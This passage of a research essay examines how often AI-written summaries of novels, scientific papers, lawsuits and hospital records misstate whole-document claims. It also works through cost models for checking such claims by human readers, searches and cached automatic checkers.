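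The experts were also writing for other experts, and people who write for the public may be less careful. For example, a press release from one of the researchers' universities, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported that the models produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is how often one model, given one of the three requests, used broader wording when summarising medical abstracts. It doesn't measure inaccuracy. The headline also states the result in the present tense, one of the three features that Peters and Chin-Yee count as generalising.

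Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly overgeneralised more than older ones. They treat Claude as an exception because no version's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. But with the plain request, the net increase in generalised conclusions on medical abstracts was −1 for Claude 2, 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise, had a net increase of 21.

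All these models are old now, and no one seems to have repeated the test with the best models of late 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything, though their true error rates could still be as high as about 4%. However, a question about a paper's methods, for example, gives the model something specific to look for, and the graders weren't checking for small changes in scope. The smaller GPT-5 Nano misunderstood the methods of some papers and then misjudged how strong their evidence was, so a mistake about one passage led to a mistake about the whole paper.

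### Novels, science, news, talks and EU law

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the same five models summarised both fiction and non-fiction, so the two can be compared. The first two columns of figures show how much higher the human summaries scored than the models' average for faithfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5, across 24 documents of each kind. The last two columns show an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supported the claims.

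| Material | Lead of published human summaries | Lead of newly written human summaries | Support in source, human | Support in source, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Science papers, for lay readers | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.75 |
| News | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Conference talks | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.72–0.75 |
| EU law | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.80 |

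Human raters saw about the same faithfulness gap for EU law and science papers as for novels, so the models' lower faithfulness isn't limited to fiction. But each faithfulness score covers every claim in a summary, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models lost points on overall conclusions or on dates and names. Liu and colleagues state that human summaries are more reliable particularly on reasoning and synthesis, but they give no scores by type of claim, even in their appendix on factuality.

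Paper length did seem to matter. Liu and colleagues divided the science papers into three equal groups by length and used AI judges to score the summaries. Human summaries outscored model summaries on faithfulness by 0.26 for the shortest papers, 0.35 for the middle group and 0.57 for the longest. This is consistent with models having more trouble combining information from longer papers, though longer papers may also be harder in other ways.

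The study has two limitations that matter for whole-document claims. First, its main automatic checks accepted a claim if either the source or the web supported it, so they tested whether the claim was true rather than whether it was faithful. The table above shows the scores with the source as the only evidence. Human writers kept their lead on four of the five kinds of material, but all five models scored higher than them on science papers. Liu and colleagues explain that people who write about science for the public add background that isn't in the paper. This is plausible, and it means that the models were more faithful on science papers in the sense of staying within the source. Second, GPT-5.4 made the judgements in all four checking methods, so their agreement is less independent than it seems.

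The other limitation is that crowd workers rated summaries of very long texts. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed Liu and colleagues' screening test, which required their scores to match those of experts. But for each novel, a rater had to judge six summaries of a text that could run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters. At 400 characters a minute, reading that much takes about four hours. If all 300 novels in the human evaluation were that long, three careful readings of each would have taken nearly 4,000 hours. The raters may have skimmed or searched the novels instead.

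The raters agreed well with each other (0.74 on a kappa-like measure for the faithfulness of the novel summaries), but Liu and colleagues had removed raters who often disagreed with the others. The freelancers in STORYSUMM also agreed with each other but missed many errors. Raters who skim are more likely to notice a wrong name than an unsupported statement about a whole novel, so the ratings are more reliable for the short news articles than for the books.

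### Five AI summaries of the study itself

Liu and colleagues also gave their own paper to the five models, asked each for an abstract, and listed the errors. They knew the paper better than anyone else, and the models couldn't have seen it in training.

All five summaries correctly state the main conclusion, that human summaries are more informative and more faithful. Liu and colleagues found eight errors elsewhere, at least one in each summary. Four are slips that a single passage can refute, such as giving eight linguistic measures instead of seven or naming the wrong statistic for agreement. Two are inventions, such as the claim that GPT and Claude write in nearly identical styles, and a reader must check the whole paper to rule them out. Liu and colleagues say the other two misstate a comparison between sets of results. This is only one paper, and it states its main conclusion repeatedly.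 The result still fits the idea that a conclusion is easy to get right when the document states it explicitly.

One of the listed errors may not be a simple error. The five models had also acted as judges, and Liu and colleagues examined what happens when each judge's scores for its own summaries count. Gemini wrote that counting these scores mainly raises the models' results on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as backwards and gave coherence and conciseness as the right answer. One passage in their paper supports them. There they report that models overtook the human writers only on coherence and conciseness when their own scores counted.

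The paper's figures support a different answer. Across the five models, including their own scores reduced the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, 0.08 on coherence, 0.07 on conciseness and 0.06 on informativeness. Gemini was right about faithfulness and wrong about informativeness, and the correction is no better. A checker has to combine 40 numbers from a table to see this, and even the authors seem to have relied on the passage instead.

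Another claim is missing from the list. GPT wrote that errors "are concentrated on claims requiring reasoning or cross-sentence synthesis", and Kimi wrote something similar. The paper's abstract supports a weaker version of this, but its results contain no breakdown that could show it. A checker would probably accept the claim after reading only the abstract, and would have to go through the results to find that it is unsupported. Unlike the dulaglutide summary, these summaries repeat an overstatement already in the source.

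### Court cases

The record of a lawsuit may consist of dozens of documents and has no ready-made conclusion, so a summary has to put together what the parties claimed, what the court decided and how the case ended. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. They used a checklist of 26 items to compare the results with summaries by legal experts, which had each taken one to four hours to write.

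The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on items with a single answer, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. The top five models scored only about 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings and on the facts behind the case, which usually have several parts in different documents. Gemini scored between 0 and 0.12 on settlements.

The apparent gap between single-passage and whole-document claims is mostly a gap in coverage. Gemini's precision was 66.6% and its recall 55.3%, and ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points above recall, so they left out more than they added. Precision doesn't measure faithfulness here either, because Dou and colleagues compared the models' summaries with the experts' summaries and not with the court documents. A correct detail that the expert had left out therefore counted against the model.

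The low scores for settlements also have little to do with scattered evidence. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and these usually appear near the end of the record, where one passage might be enough. When models read the documents in chunks and filled in the checklist as they went, recall rose by 28 points on average over the summaries of the top five models.

Omissions can still make a summary misleading. If a summary of a lawsuit correctly describes the complaint and the early rulings but leaves out the settlement, every claim in it may be faithful, but a reader will think the two sides are still fighting. Checking the claims one by one won't reveal the omission, as with the summary of *Divine Rivals* that never mentions who Carver is.

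### Hospital records

A summary of a hospital stay mixes single facts, such as a dose or a test result, with claims about the course of the illness, such as that the patient improved steadily. No study of whole hospital stays seems to give separate error rates for the two.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used similar material but a different method. Llama 3.3 summarised the hospital course in 500 records, and GPT-5 judged 6.1% of the sentences to be unsupported, or about one per summary. The published rate covers all unsupported sentences together. It also depends on GPT-5's judgement, and clinicians who checked a sample often disagreed with GPT-5 and with each other about individual sentences.

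*CliniCIRCA* (2026) separates two kinds of error in 52 summaries of mental-health patients' histories. An automatic judge found only 5 distorted facts but 257 events in the wrong place in time. If correct, these counts would suggest that models report facts well but get their order wrong. However, these are the judge's own counts, and human annotators who reviewed its findings could mark any of them as not a mistake, so the true numbers may be lower. An event's place in time is also often a single fact that one dated note can settle.

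The clearest contrast between claims about a whole period and claims about a single moment comes from reports on single hours in hospital. *TRACER* (2026) checked 153 claims in these reports against minute-by-minute records. Every claim that named a drug had the right drug, dose, route and minute. But six claims that no drug had been given in an hour were wrong, and a few overall ratings didn't fit the record, such as "low activity" for a period with many recorded movements. Statements about a whole hour were therefore riskier than statements about one minute, though the reports' narrative summaries had the fewest errors of any section, with 1 error in 20 claims. The reports also covered only an hour each, which is far shorter than a hospital stay.

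Studies of longer records describe errors about the course of an illness without giving usable rates. In *TrajOnco* (2026), a system that summarises years of records to detect cancer early, two annotators found five timing errors and six interpretation errors. The timing errors were typically findings that the system called new although an earlier note had recorded them. Some of the interpretations went too far, such as "suggestive of disease progression" for results that had other possible explanations. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that presented chronic conditions as acute complaints and old test results as part of the current visit. Adding worked examples to the instructions made these errors much rarer but didn't eliminate them.

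These errors resemble the ones in novels. If a summary wrongly calls a finding new, the note that mentions the finding still fits the claim, and only a search of all the earlier notes can show the mistake. Checking a claim of steady improvement also requires comparing values over the whole stay. In Oolong, models did worse on this kind of task as the input grew. A doctor who treated the patient might notice either mistake at once. But *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that doctors often first learn about a patient from a summary of a long record, and that a doctor who doesn't know the patient will find it hard to tell a rare but true detail from a model's mistake.

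## What it costs to check a claim that no passage settles

In 2024, checking a summary of a novel cost much more than having a model write one. For each summary in *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues spent about $2.20 on model fees and $40 on a reader to judge the claims. Each reader received $200 for checking roughly 120 claims across a book's five summaries, which took about 11 hours. That is $1.65 and 5.4 minutes per claim, at about $18 an hour. The readers also had to write reasons and find quotations, so giving only verdicts would have been quicker. Karpinska and colleagues paid NoCha's second readers a similar $1.66 to $2.77 per claim.

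None of these prices covers reading the book, because both teams hired people who had already read it.

### Six hours before the first verdict

The average novel in *FABLES* has 121,467 tokens, or about 94,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words per minute. At that rate, the average novel takes six hours. Most people would need longer, probably eight to ten hours, because they pause and reread. Because reading whole books is so expensive, Wu and colleagues had people work mostly from short sections and summaries of sections. They estimated that having someone read the entire book to write or judge each summary would have cost over 50 times as much.

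A reader can often check a single-passage claim without this investment, by finding the right page. The first claim that depends on the whole novel costs the full six hours, but later ones don't, because the reader now knows the book. If reading takes *F* minutes and judging a claim takes *v* minutes, checking *n* claims costs *F*/*n* + *v* minutes per claim. With the figures from *FABLES*:

| Claims checked | Reading time per claim | Judging time per claim | Cost per claim |
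|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours | 5.4 minutes | $111 |
| 24 (one summary) | 15 minutes | 5.4 minutes | $6.21 |
| 120 (five summaries) | 3 minutes | 5.4 minutes | $2.56 |

Once someone has read a novel to check one claim about its theme, checking another whole-document claim takes only about five more minutes, so it makes little sense to leave the rest of the summary unchecked.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, measured a similar effect on shorter texts. Their annotators checked summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, one clause at a time. The median time per clause was 41.4 seconds overall, but 115.6 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary. Krishna and colleagues think the annotators sped up as they got to know the story. Five clauses at the slower pace take less than ten minutes, while reading the story takes about twenty, so the timings probably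 leave out some of the reading.

Krishna and colleagues also tried to save work by having annotators judge only a random half of each summary. The scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as full checks did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order). Partial checks are therefore useful for comparing models, but they save little time when the source is a novel. For one summary, judging half the claims cuts the total time from 8.2 hours to 7.1, and the reader still doesn't know whether the other half contains an error.

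### Reading a few pages at random

A reader could spot-check a novel instead of spending six hours reading all of it. Suppose the novel has 475 passages of 256 tokens, the passage size that Kim and colleagues used for retrieval, and two of them refute a claim. If the reader picks five passages at random, the chance that both refuting passages are among the 470 unread ones is (470 × 469) / (475 × 474), or 97.9%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would need to read 369 passages, or 78% of the book, which takes about four hours and 40 minutes.

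The result depends heavily on how many passages refute the claim:

| Refuting passages in the book | Chance that five random passages miss them all | Passages needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 452 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 369 |
| 10 | 89.9% | 122 |
| 50 | 57.2% | 27 |

Spot checks can expose a claim that nearly every part of the text counts against, such as that a grim novel is light-hearted, but they are almost useless for catching a claim that is wrong because of one late scene.

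Even these figures are too optimistic, because a reader may not recognise a refuting passage. In the mystery set on a train, Juliet's boat trip refutes the claim that all the writers stayed behind, but only for someone who knows that Juliet is a writer. Some false claims about change have no single refuting passage.

Checking a few claims instead of a few pages has a similar weakness. If two of a summary's 24 claims are false, a reader who checks five at random will miss both 62% of the time. Readers probably also favor claims that are easy to check, such as where Iris works, over much harder ones, such as why she went to war.

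### What a search can find

Searching works much better than random reading when the right passage shares an unusual word with the claim. Krishna and colleagues took 125 clauses from summaries written by people and marked the sentences in the story that best supported each one. BM25, the word-matching formula, put the right sentence in its top five 46% of the time, and the best method they tried did so 68% of the time. Such a story has perhaps 350 sentences, so five random ones would include a given sentence less than 2% of the time.

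However, those clauses came from human-written summaries and had supporting sentences in the story. When a clause was wrong, the annotators had to search the story thoroughly before rejecting it. Nearly all of them used keyword search, and one said that it worked for names but less well for emotions and words with synonyms.

Highlighting the relevant sentences did not make annotators more accurate. They were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% of the time with them, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. But the hand-picked highlights roughly halved the time per clause for the first five clauses, to 60.4 seconds. The errors in this test were wrong names and reversed statements, and one passage could refute most of them, so highlights would probably help even less with whole-document claims. Of five annotators asked whether the highlights were enough to judge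 by, three said no and two said only sometimes.

How much a search helps with a whole-document claim depends on its type:

- For a motive, the search finds scenes that mention the motive in the claim. A later scene that reveals a different motive may use none of the same words.
- For a theme, it finds either far too much or, if the book never names the theme, nothing useful.
- For an absence, it works only if every instance would contain the search term. A reader can check that a character never returns to her home town by looking up each mention of the town, provided the book always names it. The same method fails for a claim that she never apologises, because people can apologise without using the word.

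### The price of an automatic check

In 2024, Kim and colleagues paid $1,070 to have Claude 3 Opus check 723 claims against seven whole novels. That was $1.48 per claim, nearly as much as paying a human reader who already knew the book. Almost all the money went to processing the same novels again for every claim. The novels average 98,000 tokens, so the test used about 71 million input tokens. At $15 per million, which Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists for Claude Opus 4, that comes to $1,063.

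Caching avoids most of this repetition. The provider stores the processed text after the first request and charges much less when later requests use it. For Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens of input normally cost $4. Storing them for five minutes costs $5, and each further use costs $0.20. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives $8 for ordinary input to that model and the same $0.20 for cached text. If these models split the novels into about as many tokens as before, the 723 checks would cost:

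| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with the novel sent again for every claim | $284 | $567 |
| Input, with each novel cached | $17 | $21 |
| Output, at 300 tokens per answer | $4 | $9 |
| Output, at 5,000 tokens per answer, mostly reasoning | $72 | $145 |

With caching and short answers, Opus 5.5 could check every claim for about $22, or three cents each. With long answers it would cost about $90, because generating the reasoning would then cost more than processing the input.

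The automatic checker's costs now follow the same pattern as a human reader's. Storing an average novel with Opus 5.5 costs 61 cents, and each further claim adds 2.4 cents plus the cost of the answer.

Caching also weakens the financial case for retrieval. Fifty excerpts of the size used in NoCha come to about 18,000 tokens, or 7 cents with Opus 5.5, and caching doesn't lower that cost because each claim needs different excerpts. For someone checking at least 12 claims about the same novel, the cached full text is cheaper. Five excerpts are still the cheapest option, at less than a cent, but they are the least likely to contain the evidence for a whole-document claim.

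### Rechecking the checker's verdicts

These low prices save little of a person's time if the person still has to confirm the results. Suppose an automatic checker judges 120 claims about one novel, and 12 of them (10%) are false. The checker catches 59% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, which is about how Claude 3 Opus performed in *FABLES*. It therefore flags 12 claims, seven false and five true, and accepts the other five false ones. If the person hasn't read the novel but will judge every claim correctly after doing so, there are three options:

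| What happens next | Reading | Judging | False claims left | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks all 120 claims | 6 hours | 10.9 hours | 0 | 0 |
| The person rechecks the 12 flagged claims | 6 hours | 1.1 hours | 5 | 0 |
| The person deletes the 12 flagged claims unread | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Rechecking the flagged claims saves nearly ten hours, but leaves as many errors in the summaries as deleting them would. The only benefit of the seven hours spent rechecking is that five true claims survive. For a single summary of 24 claims, the checker saves less, cutting the person's time from 8.2 hours to about 6.2, because most of the time is spent reading.

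Deleting the flagged claims lowers the share of false claims from 10% to 4.6% and costs only a few dollars. That is worthwhile for someone who wants a rough idea of a novel, but not if the conclusion the reader was looking for is among the deleted claims or the five remaining false ones.

The person could also look only at the passage the checker cites. This works for a wrong name, but not for a claim that depends on the whole book. If each of the 12 flagged claims had a one in ten chance of depending on the whole book, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. A more accurate checker would flag fewer true claims and miss fewer false ones, but confirming even one verdict on a whole-book claim would still take a person six hours.

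### When a check is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of when to check AI work. It uses four quantities: the chance *q* that a draft contains an error, the average time *κ* it takes to find an error that is there, the time *R* it takes to repair it, and the time *c* lost later if nobody finds it. Checking saves time only if *q* is greater than *κ*/(*c* − *R*). In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed. Checking then saves time if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

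If finding the error takes six hours instead of five minutes, the threshold rises to 61%. Under the model, a reader with the same stakes should therefore check a claim about where Iris works even if it is 98% likely to be right, but accept the claim that she becomes a key player in the war even if it is probably wrong. A sensible reader would leave out a claim that is probably wrong, but the model doesn't include that option. It also assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that a searcher is equally likely to find it in any given minute, which doesn't match how people read novels.

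Checking all of a summary's claims after one reading of the document takes less time per claim than rereading it for each one. A person who spends 8.2 hours on a summary with 24 claims, 10% of them false, will find 2.4 errors on average, or one per 3.4 hours. At the 2% rate of unfaithful claims that readers found for Claude 3 Opus in *FABLES*, finding one error takes 17 hours on average. The time per error rises as models improve, because there are fewer errors to find and checking a summary takes just as long.

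People might therefore want proof that a model is reliable enough to use unchecked, but getting that proof also takes a lot of work. Lijo uses a standard calculation in which 299 claims must be checked without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are false. If each novel's summary had five whole-document claims, that would mean reading 60 novels, or 360 hours at the fastest plausible pace. This may help explain why nobody has measured how often whole-document claims in real summaries are wrong. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries written by models.

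Trusting a summary too much also saves time but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. People may behave differently, but it seems unwise to tell an automatic checker that a summary comes from a reliable model.

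### What people do with the source at hand

No study seems to have timed people checking whole-document and single-passage claims separately. The closest evidence about people at work comes from medicine. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the record for some patients, and both the record and an AI summary with references to the original notes for the others.

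The physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy was about the same. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, and physicians who did this for more questions tended to finish faster. So any time the summaries saved seems to have come mostly from not opening the record.

The physicians were least willing to rely on the summary for contraindications to ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. They used it alone for 27.6% of those answers, compared with 82.7% for cardiac procedures. This may be because ruling out a contraindication requires looking through the entire record, while one note can confirm a procedure. The summaries may also have covered contraindications badly.

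Doctors often don't have time to read a patient's entire record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a simulated record before summarising it. A standard appointment with a British family doctor lasts ten minutes.

Better tools don't necessarily lead people to check more. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks AI answers about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They liked the idea of checking individual claims, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from doing much of it. The study tested answers to questions, and the evidence for a summary of a long document would usually be harder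 to show.

### Readers who already know the source

One objection to all these calculations is that many people who check summaries have already read the source. An author checking a summary of their own book doesn't need to spend six hours reading it, and neither does an editor who has just finished it. For them, a whole-document claim takes about as long to judge as any other.

The evidence supports this. Kim and colleagues told their readers that they shouldn't need to reread the book to judge most claims. NoCha's second readers agreed with the original labels 97.4% of the time, at a cost of at most a few dollars per claim. For people who have already read the book, whole-document claims may even be quicker to judge than details. Someone who has read *Six Scorched Roses* knows at once that it isn't about social media, but might have to look up the name of a minor character. *FABLES* recorded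 only the total time per book, so it can't show whether whole-document claims are generally quicker to judge.

The objection is therefore right about the effort of judging a claim, but someone still has to read the whole document first. These readers had already done so for another purpose. Anyone who needs to check a summary should first look for such a reader, who is easy to find for a popular novel. A company's five years of complaints or the full record of a lawsuit may have no such reader, because the people involved each know only part of it.

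A reader who knows the source also can't quickly convince someone else. A colleague who hasn't read the novel has to spend the six hours reading it too, or take the reader's word for it.
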